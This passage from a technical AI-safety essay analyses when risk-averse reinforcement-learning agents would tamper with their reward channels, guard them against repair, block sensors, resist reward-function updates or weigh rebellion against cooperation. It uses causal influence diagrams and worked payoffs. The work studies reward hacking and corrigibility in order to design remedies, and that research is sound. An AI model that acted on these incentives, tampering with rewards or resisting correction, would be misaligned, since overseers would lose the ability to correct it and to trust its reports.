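One objection is that a capable agent would protect the channel first rather than accept a 1% chance of repair at every step. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources, and later writers apply this argument to reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, for instance, assumes that the agent tampers only after it has gained enough power to do so safely. Ring and Orseau's mortal agent is a simple formal case, because once it controls its reward, it has only survival left to pursue.

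Security does restore the premise. The table shows what tampering is worth over 100 steps as the chance of repair falls.

| Chance of repair per step | Risk-neutral | Square-root utility | CARA, $\alpha = 0.01$ | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.8 | 55.0 | 56.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.5% | 78.5 | 72.8 | 72.6 | 9.8 |
| 0.1% | 95.1 | 93.5 | 93.2 | 51.1 |
| 0.01% | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 95.0 |

The value of extra security depends heavily on the objective. Cutting the chance of repair from 1% to 0.5% is worth 15.7 to the risk-neutral agent but only about 5 to the CVaR agent, because early repairs still make up all of the CVaR agent's worst outcomes. Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% is worth 4.4 to the risk-neutral agent and 44 to the CVaR agent. Once the chance of any repair during the episode is below 10%, the CVaR agent values further security exactly ten times as much as the risk-neutral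 agent does. For an agent that considers the worst 1% of outcomes, the factor would eventually be 100.

How far an agent would lower the repair rate depends on how much reward it must give up to do so. Suppose the rate starts at 1% and the agent gives up 1 unit of reward each time it halves the rate. The risk-neutral agent stops after five halvings, the CARA agent after six and the CVaR agent after eight. If they could lower the rate without giving up any reward, none of them would have a reason to stop, because each further reduction would still help a little.

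A reader of the newsletter of Forethought, which published *Risk-Averse AIs*, argued that AIs need diminishing marginal utility, or they might finish a task and then use up the world's resources to be surer that they had measured the result correctly. Diminishing utility of reward would not prevent this in an agent that cares only about observed reward. If the reward is either secure or lost, an agent with any increasing utility function prefers a higher chance of keeping it, however little it values additional reward. Something else has to discourage the agent from using those resources, such as losing reward for doing so.

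An agent that has tampered with its reward might use a lock to keep out a technician, but the lock would not prevent a power cut or a decision to close the project. These remaining risks matter more in long episodes, since a 0.01% chance of repair per step over 10,000 steps adds up to about the same risk as a 1% chance per step over 100. An agent planning that far ahead therefore has more reason to seek wide control of its surroundings. But trying to gain that control is also risky, and if failure would leave the agent worse off than honest work, risk aversion counts against the attempt.

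### Long-run variance

An agent might also seek control to reduce long-run variance, like the paperclip AI mentioned earlier. That AI faces great uncertainty because any action slightly changes who meets whom and which people are later born.

To measure how much this motive matters, *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the AI CARA utility with $\alpha = 0.01$ per paperclip. The AI has a 51% chance of being paid if it cooperates and a 50% chance of success if it rebels. A successful rebellion would bring 1,000 paperclips. Without long-run noise, the AI cooperates if its pay will make at least about 392.95 paperclips. The paper then adds independent noise to every outcome except a successful rebellion. Pay that will make about 393.18 paperclips is then enough for the AI to cooperate, however large the variance.

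The increase is so small because an AI whose rebellion fails is also exposed to the noise. An AI that rebels has a 50% chance of ending up unpaid and exposed, compared with 49% for an AI that cooperates. An AI that is paid is exposed too, but if its pay is high enough, this exposure matters less than the difference of one percentage point, so more noise makes rebellion worse faster than it does cooperation.

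Let $c$ be the chance of payment for cooperating, $s$ the smaller chance that rebellion succeeds and $W$ the prize. The greatest increase in pay that noise can require is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(1+\frac{s\,e^{-\alpha W}}{c-s}\right).$$

This approaches zero as the prize grows, but a bounded reward channel may not allow a large prize. With $W = 100$ instead of 1,000, the same formula gives an increase of about 296 instead of 0.23. Both figures are worst cases over all possible noise. If the noise adds or subtracts 40 with equal probability, the increase is about 7.4 for the smaller prize and 0.02 for the larger one.

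Two other parts of the argument apply poorly to a reward channel. An AI that cares about paperclips is exposed to long-run noise even after its operators shut it down, but an agent that cares only about its observed return gets zero from then on. Noise in honest rewards therefore need not make failed tampering any worse for that agent. Designers also can't always offset the noise by raising honest rewards, because a reward near the top of its range can't rise much.

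So the finding that variance hardly matters does not carry over in general, though the agent's motive to seek control may still be weak. In the 100-step example, independent noise lowers the CARA agent's valuation of honest work by only 0.12. Noise gives the agent a stronger reason to seek control when one event can affect the whole run, such as a decision to replace the reward function permanently.

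Readers also questioned the assumption that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. A sufficiently powerful AI might be almost sure of success, in which case the calculation would no longer favour cooperation. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges this and suggests that developers might be able to use less powerful AIs first to help align later ones.

Another concern is that risk-averse AIs would wait. A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* at the Effective Altruism Forum thought that failed takeover attempts might usefully warn people, whereas cautious AIs might do nothing, or accept deals, until AIs take over later. One reply, under *Risk-Averse AIs* on LessWrong, was that a failed attempt might look ambiguous and that news of it might never leave the laboratory. Another, in the discussion at Forethought, was that an AI paid to reveal evidence of misalignment would give a similar warning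 without the damage.

The concern about waiting also applies to tampering. In the 100-step example, the risk-neutral agent starts to tamper once the chance of repair falls below about 1.1% per step. The CARA agent waits until it is below about 0.87%, and the CVaR agent until it is just under 0.1%. If agents gradually get better at protecting the channel, the more cautious ones will start tampering later, and their tampering will be harder for designers to undo.

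## What causal influence diagrams can say about risk aversion

The calculations so far needed exact returns and probabilities, which designers rarely know before they run an agent. Everitt and colleagues' method needs neither. They draw the causes and effects in the agent's situation as a graph, called a causal influence diagram, and use it to identify which variables the agent could have a reason to influence. They assume throughout that the agent maximizes its expected total reward, so their findings might not hold for a risk-averse agent.

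### Reading a diagram

Square nodes are the agent's decisions. Diamonds are utilities, the quantities the agent wants to maximize. Circles are chance variables, which represent everything else, such as the state of the environment. A solid arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one variable may affect another. A dotted arrow into a square, called an information link, means that the agent knows the variable when it decides, and its policy can depend only on variables linked in this way. The arrows, solid or dotted, never form a loop.

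In the diagram of an ordinary Markov decision process, the first state $S_1$ and the first action $A_1$ both have arrows to the next state $S_2$, which has an arrow to the reward $R_2$. A dotted arrow from $S_1$ to $A_1$ means the agent sees the state before it acts. Diamonds represent the rewards, and the agent maximizes their expected sum.

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Effects travel only along arrows, so influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a path along the arrows (a directed path) from a decision to a utility. Rain may slow down a delivery robot, but influencing the rain can't be an instrumental goal because no path leads from the robot's decisions to the rain. The robot could scratch its own paint, but that can't be an instrumental goal either, since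 the paint has no path to its reward.

Everitt and colleagues add that if every path from a variable to a utility passes through one of the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to learn more from it. A robot might wipe its camera lens for this reason, because a clean lens increases its reward only by helping it choose better actions.

An arrow means only that one variable can depend on another. The actual probabilities might make the effect zero, so a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one.

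### The instrumental control incentive

*Agent Incentives* (2021) turns the path rule into a definition and a theorem. The definition asks what would happen if a single variable responded to a different decision while everything else stayed as it was. Let $X$ be the variable, and let $X_d$ be the value it would have taken if the agent had chosen $d$. Write $U$ for the agent's total utility, $U_{X_d}$ for its total utility if only $X$ changed to $X_d$, and $o$ for what the agent knows when it decides. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, under every optimal policy,

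$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid o].$$

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier version, which requires the inequality to hold for some alternative decision $d$ and some $o$ that can occur. In its example, a lecturer who cares about test results decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive on attendance if the results would differ when the lecture stayed offline but attendance changed as though it were online. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't influence illness and so has no incentive on it.

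This is narrower than asking what the agent would like to change. Carey and colleagues point out that, under an older definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

According to the theorem, a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path from the decision to a utility passes through $X$. Everitt and colleagues also apply this path rule to agents that act many times, based on the more general principle that causes act only along arrows.

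An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on its reward function without wanting to tamper with it. The definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ, and either may be larger. An agent that would lose reward by altering its reward function therefore has this incentive, even though its best plan is to leave the function alone.

### Rocks and diamonds

To model reward function tampering, Everitt and colleagues add the implemented reward function to the diagram as a chance variable, $\Theta_t$, which can change from one step to the next. In the grid world described earlier, it consists of the scores for diamonds and rocks:

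$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal}).$$

The designers assume that the agent will neither walk around the user, who would correct the scores, nor step on the tiles that flip them.

The agent's first action can affect its next reward along two paths. In $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, the agent moves objects and receives the reward for their new positions, as the designers intend. In $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, it changes the objects' scores. The standard agent uses both paths. Once it has set the scores for diamonds and rocks to +1, the grid's one diamond and two rocks could yield a reward of up to 3 per step, compared with 1 for the diamond alone under the intended scores.

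Everitt and colleagues note that tampering depends on which parts of the environment the designers regard as the reward function, so the same grid, treated as an ordinary Markov decision process, has no tampering in it. The shape of the graph alone therefore does not show which path is tampering. Even when a tampering path exists, the agent may not use it. If the implemented function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing it.

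A second version of the grid covers input tampering. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped to the camera lens, but a fifth picture would make them all fall off. The agent therefore maximizes observed reward by collecting four fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. The path is $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, where $O_2$ is the observation and $\Theta^O_2$ determines how the observation relates to the facts.

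The agent in this version relies on the same observations that its reward function uses. The diagram therefore also has paths from each observation through the next action to later rewards, which give the agent a reason to keep its view accurate. The diagram includes both motives but does not determine which is stronger.

The rules of both grids are deterministic, so an agent that knows them can work out the exact return of every plan. All four of the risk-averse objectives described earlier rank guaranteed returns by size. A risk-averse agent would therefore tamper in both grids exactly as the standard agent does, and its extra incentive would be zero. Risk aversion could make a difference only if the agent were unsure of the rules or the designers added randomness.

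### One utility node for the whole run

There appears to be no published version of the tampering diagram for a risk-averse agent. The version below and the results derived from it are new, except where a source is named.

In the standard diagram each reward is a separate diamond, and the agent adds them up. For a risk-averse agent, turn the rewards into circles and give each one an arrow to a single new diamond, whose value is

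$$U = u(R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_m),$$

where $u$ is a concave function. The rest of the diagram stays the same. The agent still maximizes the expectation of its utility node, so the definition and theorem in *Agent Incentives* apply to it without any new proof.

This resembles the oldest form of influence diagrams, which had exactly one utility node, according to Luque and Díez (2004) in *Variable elimination for influence diagrams with super-value nodes*. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) also assumes a single utility node and applies linear or exponential utility to an uncertain payoff. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) uses the same idea without diagrams. Its risk-averse planner in a Markov decision process maximizes the expected value of a concave function of total reward, and the paper investigates when that expectation exists and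 is finite. Everitt and colleagues avoid this question by assuming a finite number of steps and possible rewards.

CVaR needs one more node, because it isn't the average of any fixed function of the return. It is the highest value that the agent can get by choosing a threshold $b$ in

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,b - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\max(0,\; b - G)\right].$$

The agent chooses the threshold $b$ at the start, so $b$ appears as a square decision node. It has an arrow to the utility node and dotted arrows to the later actions. Once $b$ is fixed, the agent maximizes an ordinary expected utility that penalizes any shortfall below $b$ and adds nothing for returns above it.

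The formula gives the correct values in the coin-flip example, where honest work returns 100 or 20 with equal probability. For the worst 75% of outcomes, the best threshold is 100, which gives $100 - 40/0.75 = 46.7$. Averaging the worst 75% directly gives the same answer, $(0.5 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 100)/0.75$. For the worst 10%, the best threshold and the value are both 20.

The mean-variance objective fits in the same way. The variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number, so the agent can choose a target $b$ and maximize the expectation of $G - \lambda(G-b)^2$. This utility falls once the return is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the target, so the agent can reject a free lottery ticket. With $\lambda = 0.005$ and a target of 10, the ticket's prize of 1,000 has a utility of about −3,900.

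An agent that penalizes the variance of each step's reward separately, like the one Cacciamani and colleagues trained, needs a different diagram, with a separate utility node (diamond) for each reward and a separate target for each node. The number of utility nodes therefore depends on whether the agent is risk-averse at each step or over the whole run.

### What the graph still rules out

If no directed path from the decisions to the rewards passes through a variable, a risk-averse agent has no instrumental control incentive on it either. If the variable responded to a different decision while every chance event stayed the same, every reward would keep its value, and so would the return. This holds for each possible outcome, not only on average, just as it does in the proof of the path criterion in *Agent Incentives*. The whole distribution of returns therefore stays the same, and so does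 any objective that depends only on that distribution, including CVaR and the mean minus variance.

The list of variables that the agent might want to influence doesn't grow either. Every reward now has an arrow to the single utility node, so a variable leads to utility exactly when it leads to a reward. A risk-averse agent may need extra information links to track how much reward it has collected, but these don't add to the list. A path through such a link passes through a reward first, so every variable before the link already led to a reward, and every variable after it already followed from one of the agent's decisions.

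Risk aversion also doesn't shorten the list. Suppose a path runs from a decision through a variable to a reward. Each variable on the path could simply copy the one before it, so that the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1. An agent with any of the four objectives would choose the 1. The path test therefore gives the same result for a risk-averse agent as for a risk-neutral one.

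These results assume that the diagram includes everything that affects the reward. For a risk-neutral agent in a known environment, designers can replace a noisy reward with its average in each state without changing the agent's choices. But this removes any variable that affects only the noise. A risk-averse agent might have an incentive to influence that variable, so designers cannot safely reuse the simplified diagram for such an agent.

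### Same graph, different incentives

In the coin-flip example, suppose the agent can change one variable that affects its return. The table gives the certainty equivalent after each of three changes. The graph is the same for all three, with an arrow from the decision to the variable and another from the variable to the return.

| Effect of the change | Risk-neutral | Square-root utility | CVaR, worst 10% |
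|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 52.4 | 20 |
| Return fixed at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Better outcome raised from 100 to 180 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Return fixed at 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Fixing the return at 60 removes the spread without changing the average. The risk-neutral agent's expected utility stays the same, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the variable, but both risk-averse agents have one. Only the risk-averse agents would have an incentive to use a device that smooths out a noisy reward signal.

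Some variables matter to the risk-neutral agent but not to the CVaR agent. Raising the better outcome to 180 is worth 40 to the risk-neutral agent and nothing to the CVaR agent, which considers only the worst 10% of outcomes. Risk aversion can therefore remove incentives as well as add them.

Fixing the return at 55 gives all three agents an incentive in the formal sense, but the risk-averse agents prefer the change and the risk-neutral agent prefers to avoid it.

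A variable can also matter by changing how rewards are correlated, even if it leaves the average and spread of each reward unchanged. Suppose a run has two steps, and each pays 50 or nothing with equal probability. The mean return is 50 however the two rewards are correlated. If they are independent, an agent with square-root utility values the run as much as a certain return of 36.4. If both steps always pay or fail together, that value falls to 25. If exactly one step always pays, the return is certain and the value is 50.

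An agent that is risk-averse about the whole run has a reason to influence how the rewards vary together, unlike a risk-neutral agent or one that considers each step's reward separately. This dependence between rewards is also why a channel that might lose all its remaining rewards in a single repair was unattractive to risk-averse agents in the 100-step example.

The graph does not show the size of the extra incentive. According to *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* (2012), changing the decision maker's risk aversion changes every number in the utility node's table. The arrows stay the same. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its results cannot compare the strength of different incentives, a limitation that applies even to risk-neutral agents.

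A causal influence diagram does not even show whether risk aversion strengthens or weakens the incentive to tamper. In the earlier example of tampering that can fail, risk aversion discouraged an attempt that would leave the agent with nothing if it failed, and encouraged one that would leave it with 30. Both attempts have the same diagram. To tell them apart, designers need estimates of what the agent would receive after a failed attempt and after a bad day of honest work.

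### Reward already collected

At each step, the standard agent in Everitt and colleagues' pseudocode picks the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards. Leaving out past rewards doesn't change its choice, because an amount $c$ that it has already collected would add the same $c$ to the value of every policy.

Under a concave utility function, $c$ can change which plan is best. Take the earlier choice between honest work and a jammed signal that pays 55 for certain. With nothing collected, the square-root agent jams the signal. With exactly 25 already collected, the two options are equal, since

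$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{125}+\sqrt{45}}{2}\right)^2 - 25 = 55.$$

Once the agent has collected more than 25 in reward, it works honestly. Its diagram therefore needs information links from past rewards to later actions, which the standard diagram can leave out. If designers applied the square root only to future rewards in the standard algorithm, the agent would behave as though it had collected nothing and keep jamming the signal however much reward it had.

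CARA is the exception, since the agent's caution does not depend on what it already has. At every level of past reward, an agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ values honest work at 52.2 and jams the signal. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) explains that exponential utility follows from requiring that a sure amount added to the return raise its value by exactly that amount. *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* describes the exponential as the only utility function with a constant, non-zero degree of risk aversion.

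An agent that maximizes CVaR over the whole run has to take past reward into account, even though CVaR, like a mean-variance valuation, rises one for one with a sure addition. It must keep the threshold it chose at the start, and its later choices depend on how far its total still falls short of that threshold. Once the total passes the threshold, neither honest work nor tampering can improve its score, as long as rewards can't be negative. An agent that chose a new threshold at every step could ignore past reward, but it might then abandon the plan that had the highest CVaR at the outset. The same applies to the target in the mean-variance objective.

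Work on influence diagrams with non-additive utility supports this distinction. Tatman and Shachter (1990), in *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams*, introduced the super value node, which makes explicit in the graph how a value function splits into parts. Solvers can use this structure for dynamic programming, in which they solve the last decision first and work backwards. Luque and Díez describe super-value nodes as the sum or the product of the utilities that feed into them. The standard agent's objective is a sum. The CARA objective is a product with a minus sign in front:

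$$-e^{-\alpha(R_1 + \dots + R_m)} = -\left(e^{-\alpha R_1} \times \dots \times e^{-\alpha R_m}\right).$$

The factors from earlier steps are already fixed and positive when the agent decides, so it can ignore them. *Particle Value Functions* gives the corresponding result for reinforcement learning, a version of the Bellman equation in which the terms multiply instead of adding. The square root of the total reward doesn't split into such a sum or product, so the agent has to keep track of the reward it has already collected.

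The agent's incentive to tamper with that running total depends on how designers define its utility. Suppose the agent consults the total before acting, but its utility depends on the rewards themselves. Every path from the stored total to utility then passes through the agent's actions, so the agent's only reason to influence the total is to keep it informative. If utility instead depends on the stored total at the end of the run, a direct path leads from the total to utility, and the agent may have an instrumental goal to falsify the total. An agent that only adds up expected future rewards needs no such record, so a careless implementation of risk aversion could give the agent something new to tamper with.

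## Agents that judge the future by their current reward function

A standard agent may tamper with its reward function because the function in force later will determine how much reward it receives. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that predicts where each plan would lead, but scores the predicted states with its current reward function rather than the later one. The results and figures below for risk-averse agents are new calculations unless a source is named.

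### Scoring imagined futures

At step $t$, a standard agent looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i; \Theta_i)\right].$$

An agent that uses current-reward-function optimisation instead maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i; \Theta_t)\right].$$

The two formulas differ only in the subscript on $\Theta$. Suppose the household robot could write its own update and give itself the maximum reward in every state. Under the first formula, the update is worth the maximum reward at every later step. Under the second, the robot's present reward function scores the house after the update, so the update adds no value because the house would be no cleaner.

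The agent must be able to calculate the reward for a state without visiting it, an ability Everitt and colleagues call query access. Designers can usually provide this because a reward function is normally a computer program, but the program has to accept the agent's representation of the world. On the grid of rocks and diamonds, the designers would give the agent the reward formula and tell it which tiles hold the scores. Query access may also help the agent learn faster, because it doesn't have to discover the reward function by trial and error.

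Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter reward function tampering. He was designing Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. His solution was to have the program evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. A designer might prefer the agent to keep optimising its initial reward function, but the agent would then depend on its memory of that function. Since that memory can also change, much the same analysis applies.

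The design has a side effect called time inconsistency. If the agent is rewarded for both rocks and diamonds up to some step and only for diamonds afterwards, it may carry rocks into the goal area and later carry them out again to make room for diamonds. The design has two variants, which differ in whether the agent anticipates such reversals.

A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) anticipates changes to its reward function. It starts with the last action of the run and works out what it would do in every possible state under every possible reward function. It uses these predictions to choose the action before that, and so on back to the present. The agent uses later reward functions to predict its own behaviour, but it scores the results with its present one.

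A TI-ignoring agent plans the rest of the run as if it were certain to follow that plan, even though it will replan at every step with whatever reward function it has at that point.

Designers could end up with either variant by accident. Everitt and colleagues note that the learning algorithm SARSA, which estimates the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, may naturally be TI-considering. Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best available behaviour, may naturally be TI-ignoring.

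### Back on the grid

The results for both variants depend on two assumptions. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. It must also be state-based, meaning that the current function scores the state of the world, such as the positions of the rocks, and not how later reward functions are set. The TI-considering agent needs a third assumption, that later functions are uninformative. If they contained information about the world, the agent might want to alter them just to inform its later self better.

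On the grid where the reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first, neither agent gains by stepping on a tile that raises a score, because each judges its future by its current scores. The TI-considering agent predicts that the user would correct the function and that its later self would then stop collecting rocks, so it has a reason to walk around the user. The TI-ignoring agent takes the best route to the rocks, whether or not that route passes the user or crosses one of the tiles. If it passes the user, the user corrects the function and the agent starts collecting diamonds.

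Everitt and colleagues call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective. The TI-ignoring agent meets this definition. A strongly corrigible agent would also keep the user's means of correction working and avoid changes that are hard to reverse, and the TI-ignoring agent can fail to meet this standard. In their example, its current function rewards diamonds, so it could start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop, even if it can predict that the user wants only a million diamonds and will object to more.

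### Why risk attitude drops out

A risk-averse TI-ignoring agent applies its objective to the distribution of $\sum_i R(S_i;\Theta_t)$, where the current reward function $\Theta_t$ is already fixed when the agent acts. If the reward function is private, changing a later one does not alter the states the agent predicts for a given plan. If it is also state-based, the change does not alter how the agent scores those states. When both conditions hold, the distribution stays the same, and so does the value of any objective that depends only on it, such as expected return, square-root utility or CVaR.

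In the running example, a standard agent would give up between 40 and 80, depending on its attitude to risk, for a rewritten function that returned 100 for certain. A TI-ignoring agent values the work the same before and after the rewriting. Whatever its attitude to risk, it would give up nothing, so it has neither the ordinary incentive to tamper nor the extra one.

The assumption of privacy matters because, as Everitt and colleagues mention, changing one's reward function can be essential to making a good contract when programs can read one another's code. Suppose a partner helps only agents with a particular reward function, and its help would turn the uncertain 100 or 20 into a certain 60. A risk-neutral agent has no reason to change its function, but the square-root agent would give up as much as 7.6 to change its own.

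An agent that must track the reward it has already collected should rescore its past states with its current reward function. Otherwise, a faulty function could inflate the running total and change the agent's later choices.

Even when risk aversion gives the agent no reason to tamper, it affects the agent's other actions. Suppose the agent would produce either 100 or 20 diamonds by working itself, while the unstoppable process would produce 55 for certain. The risk-neutral agent would do the work itself, and the square-root agent would start the process. Risk aversion can therefore make irreversible actions more attractive to an agent that has no interest in changing its reward function.

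### Paying to keep the function

A TI-considering agent also gains nothing from higher scores under a new reward function. But it takes into account that its later actions will depend on the reward function it has then, so preserving the current function can be an instrumental goal.

Suppose the rest of the run is worth 10 by the agent's current reward function if that function stays unchanged. There is a 30% chance of an update, after which the agent's later actions would be worth 0 by the current function. A risk-neutral agent values the run at 7 and would give up as much as 3 to block the update. The square-root agent values it at $(0.7\sqrt{10})^2 = 4.9$ and would give up as much as 5.1. The CVaR agent would give up all 10, because the chance of an update exceeds the 10% of outcomes it considers. In this example, risk aversion adds to the incentive to resist correction.

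For the square-root agent, the extra incentive is $10q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the chance of an update. It peaks at 2.5 when $q = 0.5$ and falls to zero when the update is certain. Announcing updates in advance would therefore remove the extra incentive, but it would not make the agent more cooperative overall, because all three agents would give up as much as 10 to block an update they knew was coming.

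Smaller changes to the reward function help more. If the updated agent would still achieve 6 by the old standard, the risk-neutral agent would give up only 1.2 to prevent the update entirely, and the square-root agent 1.3. But the square-root agent may give up less than the risk-neutral agent for protection that only makes an update less likely, as with tampering that only improves the odds.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that when people might revoke an agent's goals, the expected loss has the same sign under any increasing utility function. However, the exact thresholds he derives hold only for risk-neutral agents.

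An agent's wish to preserve its reward function can be useful because it leads the agent to guard against accidents and intruders. Hibbard (2012) argues in *Model-based Utility Functions* that, under some usual assumptions, agents that can modify their own utility functions will choose not to. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent can generally protect itself and still accept correction only if it can tell which changes come from the user.

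A CVaR agent that resets its threshold at each step can also be inconsistent over time, even if its reward function never changes.

### False inputs

Judging the future by the current reward function does not prevent input tampering if that function scores observations. The agent then evaluates $R(O_i;\Theta_t)$, and a faked observation can change the result even though the function stays the same. A picture over the camera that made the function return 100 for certain would be worth as much to this agent as to a standard one, so the extra incentive from risk aversion is just as large.

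One of the two remedies Everitt and colleagues discuss is a history-based reward function, which scores the full record of actions and observations, not just the latest observation. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. In the grid with fake diamonds, it would give reward only if the agent took one step up, moved to the right and then stopped. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such a strict function would be of little use, because programming the policy directly would usually be easier. Designers want a function that rewards completing the task, however the agent does it.

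Such a function might detect only some tampering. If it gives zero reward when the record reveals tampering, getting caught is like a failed attempt in the earlier example, and risk aversion again favours honesty. Detecting about 28% of attempts is enough to deter the square-root agent, while deterring the risk-neutral agent takes 40%.

A history-based reward function cannot penalize anything once the agent has replaced it. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining history-based rewards with a protection against reward function tampering, such as current-reward-function optimisation.

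### Rewards based on beliefs

The other remedy is Hibbard's proposal to base utility on the agent's model of the world. The agent first infers from its history $h$ of actions and observations which program $q$ best explains its environment. It then considers each possible history $z$ of the program's hidden states and averages their utilities:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z \mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Hibbard tests the idea on a tiny environment with three hidden variables, each true or false. The agent's sensors show two of them, and it gets a reward of 1 at each step where it guesses the third correctly. The variables mostly run through a repeating cycle of seven patterns, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent can switch on a delusion box, which lets it write its own sensor readings. It would then lose track of the cycle and guess less accurately, so it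 leaves the box off.

Hibbard gives two such examples but no proof for a broad class of agents. The designers also have to describe what they care about well enough for the agent to find it in the model it learns. And the agent values its sensors only because the environment is partly random. In a fully predictable environment, it would no longer need them once it had learned an accurate model.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states formally that an agent whose utility depends only on the inner state of the world has no incentive to delude itself, whereas an agent whose utility is the reward signal does. The paper also reports Hibbard's view that his proposal is different in spirit from these inner-state utility functions.

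In Everitt and colleagues' version, the reward function takes the agent's belief state as input, but different predictive models can encode the same belief differently. One might write 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched between these models and kept its reward function, it would start pursuing the opposite outcome. A TI-considering agent may therefore want to preserve its predictive model, but a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model if the model is private and the reward function is fixed.

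Belief-based rewards solve the input problem if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly and observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. Both conditions can be met in the grid with fake diamonds. The agent starts with a clear view and can restore it later, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model trained to predict observations.

### Blocking the sensor

Risk aversion creates a problem for belief-based rewards that would not show up in a risk-neutral analysis. Suppose the agent has finished its work, and the result is worth 100 or 20 with equal probability. A sensor is about to reveal which. The reward function assigns each belief the average reward of the states the agent considers possible, and the agent applies its risk-averse objective to these averages.

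If the sensor works, the agent will become certain one way or the other, so its reward is a gamble between 100 and 20. If the agent blocks the sensor, it stays undecided and its reward is 60 for certain. The diamonds in the goal area are the same in both cases. The risk-neutral agent is indifferent, but the square-root agent gains the equivalent of 7.6 in reward by blocking the sensor. Its reward function and beliefs are both accurate, and it has not faked anything.

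Let $O$ be the sensor's reading. A working sensor gives the agent $\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbb{E}[R(S)\mid O])\big]$, and a blocked one gives it $u(\mathbb{E}[R(S)])$. If $u$ is concave, the second value is at least as large as the first. The agent has more incentive to block a better sensor. For example, a sensor that identified the state correctly only 80% of the time would move the reward to 84 or 36, and the square-root agent would gain only 2.5 by blocking it.

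The agent also has a reason to leave the sensor alone if it can act on the information. Suppose that it could repair some of the damage after learning of a bad result. The risk-neutral agent would keep the sensor for any improvement. The square-root agent would block it unless the repair raised the bad result from 20 to at least 30.2, and the CVaR agent would require at least 60. Hibbard's agent keeps its sensors because it needs them to guess well, so the incentive to block the sensor should be strongest near the end of a task, when the agent has few decisions left that new information could improve.

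Applying the risk-averse function to each possible state before averaging fixes this problem. An undecided agent's average utility then equals the utility it expects from a working sensor. For CVaR, the agent can apply the threshold formula given earlier to each possible return. The table gives the certainty equivalents.

| Objective and order of steps | Sensor works | Sensor blocked | Gain from blocking |
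|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Square root, applied after averaging | 52.4 | 60 | 7.6 |
| Square root, applied to each state | 52.4 | 52.4 | 0 |
| CVaR (worst 10%), applied after averaging | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| CVaR (worst 10%), applied to each state | 20 | 20 | 0 |

After the repair, any useful information is a reason to keep the sensor, just as it is for the risk-neutral agent.

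Hibbard's formula already has the right order if the designers build risk aversion into $u_q(h,z)$, the utility of each hidden history. The problem arises if they apply it to $u(h)$ afterwards. In a run with several steps, the risk-averse function must also apply to the total return of a whole history. The value of that total depends on whether good rewards tend to occur together, which an agent that stored only the reward probabilities for each step could not account for.

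Everitt and colleagues also note that a reward function need only give reward when the task is clearly complete. A similar rule would give an uncertain agent only the reward it is sure of, which here is 20. The risk-neutral agent would then give up as much as 40 to keep the sensor working, and the square-root agent as much as 32.4. Neither would block the sensor, but both might give up a lot of reward to confirm a result they can no longer affect.

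### Modification-Considering Value Learning

For years, researchers discussed these designs mainly in theory. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, developed a practical version and found no earlier work that had tested the idea empirically. Their method, MCVL, starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that stores experiences, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and trains on them repeatedly. MCVL adds a check on whether learning from a new experience would make the agent's behaviour worse by the agent's current standards.

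1. The agent compares the reward it has just received with the prediction of a learned reward model. If the two nearly agree, it stores the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. By default, each copy gets 5,000 training steps.
3. It simulates both copies, by default in 20 trial runs of 30 steps each. Its current reward model scores each step, and its current value function estimates what would follow.
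4. If the copy with the new experience scores at least as well on average, the agent stores the experience. If not, it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

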